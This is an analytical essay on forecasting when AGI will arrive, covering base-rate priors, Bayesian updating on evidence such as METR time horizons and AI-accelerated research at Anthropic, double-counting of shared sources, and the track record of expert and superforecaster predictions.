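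In 2021, a non-specialist who had spent about 40 hours on the question published a forecast that gave 20% of the weight to their own view and 80% to what they called the outside view. The outside view was a mixture, including 30% for a version of Davidson's framework, 10% for a 2016 survey of AI researchers, and 10% each for people known for expecting AI early or late. The forecaster then shifted half of the outside view later by seven years to allow for suspected biases. The result was a 21% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and 37% by 2100.

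Publishing the weights let readers find the weak points. One reader objected to giving 10% each to the early and late camps, because this included whatever forecasts happened to be around without judging the reasoning behind them. Another found it very hard to believe the forecaster's 57% probability that AGI would not transform the world. That judgment made the forecaster's own probabilities for transformative AI about half as high as those for AGI. The forecaster also admitted that nearly all the people in the outside view belonged to the same community.

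### Counting one source twice

Counting forecasts that repeat the same evidence as independent is a serious mistake when combining them. Suppose your prior for an event is 10%, and two people each report evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5. Your probability should rise to about 74% if their evidence is independent, but only to about 36% if they both read the same report. Averaging forecasts is less sensitive to this mistake, but it still gives extra weight to a source that several forecasts repeat.

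In Epoch AI's tables, for example, Cotra's model has half the weight among the models. Her personal forecast, which she derived by updating that model's inputs, has 17% of the weight among the judgments, and Karnofsky's, which drew on her work and Davidson's, has another 12%. Epoch AI kept the two pools separate, but a reader who averaged their results, 27% and 57%, would count Cotra's model at least twice.

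Other forecasters may rely on the same source without mentioning it. In October 2022, 91 users of two forums where people discuss AI risk answered a survey about whose views on timelines they relied on. They most often named themselves and Cotra, according to *Deference on AI timelines*, so a poll of those 91 people about AGI would partly count Cotra's view many times. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* found that most recent median forecasts fell 10 to 40 years ahead, but warned against giving the agreement much weight, since people may have copied one another's conclusions.

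Large surveys of AI researchers are less exposed to copying within one small community, but several published estimates can come from the same respondents. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was more than 60 years later. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* reanalyzes expert surveys and reports that the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103. A forecaster who pools these estimates as separate sources may be counting the same people several times.

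Davidson's own mixture has a milder version of the problem. Calendar years, researcher-years and the exchange-rate method together have 65% of the central weight, and all use a first-trial probability of 1/300, which he drew from the same few reference classes. If that estimate is wrong, they are all wrong in the same direction, so agreement between them is no evidence that it is right. Spreading the weight equally over 1/100, 1/300 and 1/1000 leaves the total at about 7%, but the three values separately give between 4.7% and 10%.

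One remedy is for forecasters to say whom they are deferring to. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* suggests statements such as "I just defer to Ajeya’s timelines", which let a listener disregard the repeated forecast and consult the original. In *Broad timelines*, a forecaster goes further and publishes probabilities close to what he would believe without deferring to anyone, so that others don't repeat his borrowed opinions as if they were new. He concedes that he can't fully separate his own views from other people's, because he formed his by talking to many of them.

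## Updating the prior on what is known about AI

At the end of 2026, the person in Davidson's thought experiment leaves isolation and reads the news. If they counted calendar years and used a first-trial probability of 1/300, they start with a 2.6% probability of AGI by the end of 2036. They would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 37 to raise that to 50%. Someone who used Gott's formula would start with 12.5% and need a ratio of only 7.

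| Prior at the end of 2026 | AGI by 2036 | Ratio needed to reach 20% | Ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years, 1/300 | 2.6% | 9 | 37 |
| Davidson's mixture, $100 billion run in 2036 | 5% | 5 | 19 |
| Training computation, aggressive path | 10% | 2.3 | 9 |
| Gott's formula | 12.5% | 1.8 | 7 |

A ratio of 37 can occur, since the bank's fraud software had one of 47.5. But the bank knows how often its software flags honest payments because it has processed a great many of them. A forecaster has no past cases that show what AI systems could do ten years before AGI, and so has to judge how likely each piece of evidence would be if AGI arrives by 2036, and how likely if it doesn't.

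### The many ways for AGI not to arrive by 2036

The second of those judgments is harder, because "not by 2036" covers both 2037 and the year 3000. At 1/300, the prior assigns a 2.6% probability to AGI arriving by the end of 2036, 5.8% to the years from 2037 to 2060, and 91.6% to later dates.

Today's AI systems would be much more surprising if AGI were a century away than if it were twenty years away. They are therefore strong evidence against late dates, but they may hardly help to distinguish 2033 from 2043. Suppose the evidence rules out every date after 2060 and does nothing else. The probability of AGI by 2036 then rises only to 31%, because the prior gave the years from 2037 to 2060 more than twice as much probability as the ten years before them. To reach 50%, the forecaster also needs evidence that is at least 2.2 times as likely if AGI comes by 2036 as if it comes from 2037 to 2060.

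Evidence about how fast AI is improving, or about what might stop it, can justify updating the prior, but a high test score rarely does.

### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of the speed of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to finish each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time. Until this autumn, that length had been doubling about every four months.

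METR published a new version in November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

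However, equal multiples of task length aren't equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes progress look faster than it was in the years when AI systems' horizons were passing through the 2-to-30-minute range. Recent systems are less affected because their horizons are longer than that.

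AGI by 2036 almost requires fast growth in time horizons, since AI that can't finish a day's work in software is unlikely to be able to do everyone's job ten years later. Growth could be just as fast now if AGI arrives later, because progress could slow down when developers run short of chips, power or data. But such fast growth would be more surprising if AGI arrives in 2150 than if it arrives in 2050.

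Forecasters learn less from a benchmark once a system gets almost everything right, because the test can no longer measure how quickly later systems improve. GPT-6 Astra reached that point on the ARC Prize puzzles with one version of the software around it. For decades, AI systems have also passed tests that people once thought would require general intelligence, and AGI has not followed.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

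In August 2026, a skeptic could have cited Anthropic's statement that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speedup above two plausible.

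Newer evidence has largely removed this argument. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing researchers. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

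The figure is less certain than the interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analysis methods, and only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but is very unsure of that share. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. However, METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that conclusion.

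Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Enthusiastic users would probably report large gains whether or not AGI was near, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

METR's conclusion is also weaker evidence for the public than the underlying data were for METR, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal by saying that the details could help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That may be a good reason, but readers still can't check whether they would have interpreted the data the same way.

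Many people found the result surprising. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But their surprise doesn't make the result strong evidence for early AGI, because an acceleration limited to tasks that computers can check could occur whether or not AGI arrives early.

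### Judgment and ordinary work

The same METR update that extended the time horizons included tasks with no automatic check. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, Newsroom America reports, AI systems scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. AGI would have to do such work, and developers can't easily train for it by rewarding correct answers.

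In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that the AI systems OpenAI and Google use internally handle much shorter tasks in real research than their benchmark results suggest. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success also grew much more slowly than extrapolating METR's trend would predict. If that continues, the time-horizon trend will be a poor guide to when AI can do whole jobs.

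Four months is a short period, and people may give a better system harder and less clearly specified work, which would hide some of its improvement. Even so, a forecaster would expect to see these results more often if AGI is not coming by 2036 than if it is.

### A worked update

The table combines the three kinds of evidence. Its likelihoods are illustrative judgments, each conditional on the evidence in the rows above it.

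| Evidence | Likelihood if AGI comes by 2036 | If it comes in 2037–2060 | If it comes later | AGI by 2036 after this evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet (1/300 prior) | | | | 2.6% |
| Rapid growth in time horizons and test scores | 80% | 50% | 10% | 15% |
| Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before | 50% | 30% | 20% | 28% |
| Weak results on judgment and real research | 40% | 60% | 80% | 18% |

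The overall likelihood ratio is about 8. Most of that comes from the 10% chance of seeing such rapid growth if AGI is more than 34 years away. If this chance is 3% instead, the final probability is 31%, and if it is 20%, 11%.

This number is hard to choose because it depends on whether a technology can be very good at software and mathematics and still be far from AGI. Chess programs show that AI can surpass people at one demanding task without coming close to AGI. Current systems do far more kinds of work, so the comparison is weaker than it used to be, but it still has some value.

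The prior also matters. A forecaster who starts from Gott's 12.5% and uses the same likelihoods ends at 41%. Two people who agree about what every piece of evidence shows can therefore reach probabilities that differ by more than a factor of two.

### Results that share a cause

Benchmark results can overlap, as two people's reports of the same evidence do. Treating three results with a likelihood ratio of 4 each as independent gives a combined ratio of 64, which raises a probability of 2.6% to 63%. If one improvement in training produced all three, the probability should rise only to about 10%.

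The correct ratio for a new result takes the old ones into account:

P(new result | old results, AGI by 2036) ÷ P(new result | old results, no AGI by 2036)

If a system has already solved one set of very hard mathematics problems, it will probably solve a similar set whether or not AGI is near. For example, if the probability of solving the second set is 95% when AGI is near and 90% when it is not, success has a likelihood ratio of less than 1.1.

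Reports about Anthropic's pace overlap in the same way. The technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speedup of 1.7, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae. Both figures draw on much the same data, so a forecaster should use only the later one.

Forecasts can also rely on the same evidence. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, rely heavily on METR's time horizons. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, says he mostly defers to the Project. Someone who updates on METR's data, then on the Project's forecast, and then on Alexander's has counted METR's data three times.

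### Working backwards from a panel of experts

A forecaster can avoid choosing likelihoods by taking a published forecast and calculating how strong the evidence must be to move the prior to that forecast. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is useful for this because its questions are precise. Its organizers regularly survey AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have strong records on earlier forecasting questions.

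The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports panelists' forecasts, from the wave that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, of whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median probability was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. If it does happen, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median date is 2047.

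Multiplying the experts' 80% by these conditional chances gives about 20% by 2039. The 1/300 prior gives 3.4%, so the implied likelihood ratio is about 7.

| AGI by the end of | LEAP experts | 1/300 prior from the end of 2026 | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 3.4% | 7 |
| 2050 | 40% | 6.1% | 10 |
| 2065 | 60% | 9.6% | 14 |
| 2100 | 80% | 17% | 20 |

The ratio grows with the date because the experts disagree with the prior mostly about the distant future. The prior gives AGI an 83% chance of arriving after 2100, while the experts give only a 20% chance that it arrives after 2100, never arrives or goes unrecognized. If we updated the prior on evidence that was 13 times as likely if AGI comes by 2060 as if it comes later, and that favored no particular date before 2060, the probability of AGI would rise to 22% by 2039 and 39% by 2050, close to the experts' estimates.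 The experts may therefore be much more confident that AGI is decades, not centuries, away than they are about which decade it will arrive in.

If the prior comes from Gott's formula, reaching the same 20% by 2039 requires a ratio of only about 1.3. An expert who started with that prior would have barely changed their mind after considering the whole record of AI, which is a reason to doubt that many experts started there.

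These ratios are approximate. Multiplying one median by another doesn't necessarily give the median expert's own probability, and LEAP's AGI isn't Davidson's:

- LEAP specifies the share of tasks and the human standard, which Davidson leaves open. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
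- LEAP lets the system cost up to five times as much as human labor, while Davidson allows no extra cost.
- LEAP's system has to be on sale, and most panelists have to agree that it qualifies. Davidson's AGI only has to exist.

The looser limit on cost makes LEAP's AGI easier to reach, but the need for a commercial product and a majority vote would make its date later. If the delay matters more, the experts would give Davidson's AGI a higher probability by 2039, and the true ratio is above 7. (A footnote to the published results defines AGI differently again, as a commercial system that outperforms the best human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

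Another question from the same survey points to a larger update. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact will at least match that of agriculture by 2040. That is higher than the 20% for AGI by 2039, although the 20% comes from medians rather than averages. Some experts may expect AI to transform society before it meets LEAP's definition of AGI.

The survey also closed before participants could consider much of the evidence above. They expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be about three and a half hours. METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, while the survey was still open.

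### Models that start from mechanisms

Some forecasters start from something other than a base rate. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model estimates the computation needed to train transformative AI from several "biological anchors", including the lifetime and evolution totals that Davidson also used and estimates for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain. She used her judgment to weight the anchors, then combined them with forecasts of better algorithms, cheaper hardware and higher spending.

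Moving from Davidson's 11% by 2050 to the 47% that Epoch AI lists for Cotra's model requires a likelihood ratio of about 7. A forecaster who starts at 11% and accepts her model therefore has to treat its reasoning as evidence of about that strength.

Davidson's mixture and Cotra's model aren't fully independent, though. Davidson used some of the same biological comparisons as Cotra and took his forecasts of spending and hardware prices from a draft of her report. Anyone who starts from his mixture and then updates on her model counts this material twice, so the calendar-year prior is a cleaner starting point.

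The weights on the anchors in Cotra's model are also a prior, because present AI systems don't directly show whether training AGI would take as much computation as a human lifetime or as much as evolution. These amounts differ by about 17 orders of magnitude, so the weights strongly affect the forecast date.

The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on trends in what AI can do. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. New results had led them to shorten their estimates of how long time horizons take to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.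 Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A simple extrapolation shows how much such choices matter. It starts from the 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR reported in May 2026 and counts 2,000 hours to a working year:

| Time horizon required | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
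|---|---|---|
| One year of work | Mid-2029 | Mid-2030 |
| Three years of work | End of 2029 | Mid-2031 |

Every date in the table is later than Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028. His forecast also depends on the growth speeding up, for instance because AI helps develop better AI. METR's data from 2026 offer some support for this, but a forecaster must still decide how much weight to give a short acceleration relative to the longer trend. That decision is a prior about trends, and base rates for how long other exponential trends lasted would help inform it.

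The Project has since added two more ways of setting the requirement, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo found it striking that all three gave nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs for all three, as Davidson did for his four reference classes, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

The forecasters also adjust their models' outputs. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that in April 2025 two versions of their model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland put his own median at 2030 because the model might be conceptually flawed or leave something out. He added the extra years because he generally expected models of this type to miss obstacles, and he had no specific mechanism in mind. Kahneman and Tversky gave much the same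 reason for looking at how long similar projects had taken.

Alexander does something similar at the late end of his forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He puts 25% after 2045 partly because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything", and partly to leave room for the outside view, by which he means that some smart people expect slow progress. This is deference to other people rather than use of a reference class.

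Alexander's 25% chance of AGI arriving after 2045 can still be compared with a base rate. The 1/300 prior puts that chance at 95%. If his other reasons made him certain of AGI by 2045, he would get 25% by giving the prior a weight of about 26%. Those reasons surely leave some chance of a later date, so the weight he implicitly gives such a prior is smaller.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Nobody who sets a prior today has really been isolated from news of AI, so the same evidence can be counted twice. Suppose a forecaster is impressed by current AI systems and chooses a first-trial probability of 1/100 instead of 1/300. This raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 2.6% to 5.6%, equivalent to applying a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. If the forecaster then updates on those same systems with a ratio of 7, the result is 29%, compared with 16% when starting from 1/300.

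It helps to use a prior published before the evidence came in. Davidson settled on 1/300 by early 2021, so events in 2025 and 2026 cannot have influenced him. He did know about GPT-3 and the rapid growth of AI research, which may have made him more willing to take high values seriously.

Expert opinions create a similar overlap. Davidson suggests updating towards expert surveys as far as one trusts them, and the AI Futures Project argues for paying some attention to what AI companies' researchers expect. If none of them thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must count slightly in its favor. But many of these researchers formed their views by watching the same trends, so their opinions add only what they know beyond the published results, such as how unreleased models perform.

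The opposite mistake is to return to the prior after every surprise. Three independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, should raise a forecaster's probability from 2.6% to 7.5%, then 20%, then 42%. A forecaster who starts again from 2.6% each time never gets past 7.5%. The latest probability already takes the base rate into account, so each update should start from there.

In 2021 Lifland's median for AGI was about 2060, partly because he assumed that people interested in AI safety were biased towards early dates. In July 2022, after AI systems did far better than he had expected on two benchmarks, he moved it to about 2050, and by April 2025 it was 2031. A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule can't predict the direction of their next change of mind, because they would make any predictable change at once. A long run of moves in one direction therefore suggests that the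 earlier moves were too small, though it can also happen by chance. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median moved later during 2025, to 2035, then earlier again in response to the Project's evidence from early 2026.

### Ruling out the next few years

In 2021 Davidson thought his own probabilities of AGI in the near future were too high. AI systems were far from being able to run a company, write a novel, conduct scientific research or be a good parent, and although progress was fast, it seemed unlikely to close the gap within a few years. He suggested that readers who agreed could treat the years to 2025 as if they had already passed without AGI.

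That advice proved sound, but it is harder to justify now. Ruling out the five years from 2027 to 2031 would halve the calendar-year prior for 2036, from 2.6% to 1.3%. AI systems still fall short on judgment, and METR found that Anthropic's research advances mainly through people working with AI rather than AI working alone. Yet METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. In the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Few people could confidently say in 2026 that the remaining gap will take more than five years to close.

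Ruling out only 2027 is easier to defend, and lowers the prior to just 2.4%. Even this correction risks counting the same evidence twice, because it rests on the same weakness on judgment and real research that lowered the worked example from 28% to 18%. A forecaster who has made that update has already lowered the chance of AGI in 2027, and should cut it further only if the remaining gaps make AGI much less likely in 2027 than in the years after.

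## Checking the method against its record

Nobody can score a forecast of when AGI will arrive until it does. But researchers have scored many base-rate forecasts on other subjects, and have begun to score forecasts of smaller advances in AI.

### Construction costs and geopolitical questions

The best evidence that reference classes work comes from construction. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the forecast and final costs of 258 transport projects completed in 20 countries between 1927 and 1998. Almost nine in ten cost more than planners had expected when they decided to build.

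| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% | 38 points |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% | 62 points |
| Roads | 167 | 20% | 30 points |
| All | 258 | 28% | 39 points |

Planners' forecasts did not improve over those 70 years, so the errors on past projects were a good guide to the error on the next one. In 2004, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI used this record to calculate surcharges for Britain's Department for Transport. A rail planner who accepts an even chance of going over budget adds 40% to the estimate, and one who accepts only a one-in-five chance adds 57%. For a proposed tram line in Edinburgh with a base cost of £255 million, these surcharges gave budgets of £357 million and £400 million.

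The overruns are better established than the benefits of correcting for them, because contractors who know that a client has 57% in reserve may find ways to spend it. *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era* (Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2018) also argues that Flyvbjerg exaggerates the overruns by measuring them from early estimates, before engineers have settled the design. Even so, a railway planner can learn from dozens of earlier railways, most of which took years rather than decades to build, whereas a forecaster of AGI has no comparable record.

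The Good Judgment Project tested the method in a randomized experiment. Between 2011 and 2015, thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for nearly 500 questions about world politics in a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. The organizers randomly assigned some volunteers to take a tutorial of less than an hour, which taught them, among other things, to look for comparison classes (the project's name for reference classes). *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen, Mellers and colleagues, 2016) reports that the tutorial improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in each of the four years.

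The study measured accuracy with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability someone gave and what happened. A 10% improvement in that score is roughly what a forecaster gets by reducing a typical error from 30 percentage points to 28.5. This effect is small, though worthwhile for an hour's work, and the tutorial covered so many techniques that nobody can say how much of the effect came from comparison classes. Most of the questions closed within a few months, and few lasted much more than a year.

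### Accuracy over decades

Evidence about longer-range forecasts is scarce. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner say that the experts in Tetlock's earlier research did little better than chance when forecasting roughly five years ahead. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for a new type of forecasting tournament, notes that debates about the long term tend to stall because people lack reliable ways to weigh competing claims.

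Forecasters had an easier task in a later study, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski, Satopää and colleagues, 2023), which scored judgments made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions asked which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change, both rare events. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy declined faster on borders as the horizon lengthened. So some long-range forecasts are informative, at least where change is slow and there are many countries to compare.

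In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technological innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel judge the list. The panel rated fewer than half of the forecasts as good and timely, but it approved about 80% of those about computers and communications, where costs had fallen steadily for decades. This is modest support for extending trends in computing, but the list came from only two people and gave no probabilities to score.

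### Predictions of AI that failed

AI has a long record of forecasts. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, most made between 1950 and 2012. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction. The predictions that had already failed looked much like those that had not yet come due.

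Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's. Katja Grace of AI Impacts found in 2016 that this conclusion came from a spreadsheet error. They had identified experts using a column that actually recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, for example by appealing to an expert's authority. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. So their data don't show that experts know no more than anyone else, though the predictions still cluster around 20 years.

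If people say AI is "about twenty years" away in every decade, hearing it again gives a likelihood ratio close to 1, because they would say it whether or not it were true. They said it in the 1960s, when it was false. A forecaster should therefore ignore a date given without reasons and keep the prior. There are two problems with the common argument that AI forecasters are wrong now because they were wrong before, which would justify going below the prior.

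One problem with lowering a prior because past predictions failed is that it can count the same failure many times. The predictions that human-level AI would arrive before 2012 all failed for the same reason, that it had not arrived by then. If Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions are treated as 95 independent failures, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1/97 chance of being right. But the 60 years from 1956 to 2016 contain only three separate twenty-year periods, and after three failures the rule gives a 1/5 chance for the next period. The rule's excessive optimism about the 1950s affects both figures, but they differ only because the failures are counted differently. Davidson's priors already account for every year without AGI, so someone who starts from one of them and then lowers it because past predictions failed is counting those years twice.

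The other problem is that whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2300, every prediction of an earlier date will have failed by then. The argument would therefore seem just as convincing the year before AGI as it did in 1985.

Early forecasters were also not all as optimistic as Simon. In 1972 Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists, and most expected human-level machines to take 50 years or more. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), found that excitement about AI did peak between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate how extreme the best-known predictions were. Past failures are a good reason to check what today's forecasts are based on, and any measured trend behind them needs to be assessed separately.

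### The Persuasion Tournament of 2022

More recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and the rest experts. They forecast and discussed in four stages, and the institute rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants made their last changes on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

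By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results that then occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
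| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | 9.7% | 24.6% |

People often quote the superforecasters' 9.7% and 2.3% together, but the first figure includes the second. Without the olympiad, the average is 12.2%.

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, they would favor the experts' view of AI by a likelihood ratio of about 65. But better language models contributed to all four, so the correct ratio is far lower, perhaps not much above 3.7, the largest ratio for any single result.

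Participants underestimated progress in AI, but they expected much faster progress in climate technology than occurred. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. A forecaster who inferred from the AI results that superforecasters underestimate technology in general, and adjusted their hydrogen forecast accordingly, would have made it less accurate.

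Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors both rules. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

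The success of the no-change rule supports using base rates, since the rule is a very crude way of relying on the past. But its success depended heavily on the mix of questions, as it would have failed badly on the four about AI.

### Misses with other causes

We can't tell from a low probability alone whether the forecaster relied on a base rate. Someone may have put the chance of the olympiad gold at 2% because no computer had ever won one, or because they thought language models couldn't reason. To tell these apart, we need forecasters' written reasons, which the LEAP surveys collect.

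A forecast can also miss because of how a test works. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and to reach 33% only by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But the section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader commented that four earlier systems had each solved one problem, and had solved three different problems between them. The experts did underestimate progress, but comparing five problems with one exaggerates how much the state of the art had improved.

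### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to solve one of them, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median expert forecast of 60%. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%.

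LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that many low forecasters gave as a reason that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, while high forecasters mostly ignored this rate or argued that AI had made it irrelevant. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, thought even one in 25 years was too high. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he says the problems had been around for roughly 100 years on average, not 25.

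None of these accounts includes a probability based on the rate. Grigori Perelman solved the Poincaré conjecture about three years after Clay published its list, and the other six problems were still unsolved in 2025, after 25 years on the list. That makes one solution in about 153 problem-years. Counting 100 years for each of the seven problems gives one in 700 problem-years. The table applies both rates to the six remaining problems from the end of 2025 and compares the resulting probabilities with the forecasts.

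| | By the end of 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any solution, at one per 153 problem-years | 8% | 18% | 45% |
| Any solution, at one per 700 problem-years | 2% | 4% | 12% |
| LEAP's median expert (with AI's help) | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Mayland (with AI's help) | 2% | 40% | 80% |

The higher rate is better because Clay chose problems that were still open in 2000, so including earlier years adds many failures and no possible successes. Davidson's list of technologies has the opposite bias, because it includes only successes. AI Impacts' rate for mathematical conjectures, about 1/170 a year, also gives results close to the first row.

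So the past rate of solutions did not justify a very low forecast. It implied about an 18% chance of another solution by 2030, with or without AI, though one success in 153 problem-years is weak evidence and is compatible with anything from 1% to 60%. The experts' 20% was for a narrower event, a solution to which AI contributed, so most of them must have expected AI to raise the rate.

Forecasters with low estimates also gave reasons unrelated to base rates. Some thought that language models could only recombine known techniques, while these problems needed new concepts. Many cited Clay's rules, under which the institute considers a solution only after two years in print and general acceptance by mathematicians. Perelman's proof received the award more than seven years after publication. Mayland interpreted the question as requiring Clay's recognition, and so almost ruled out 2027.

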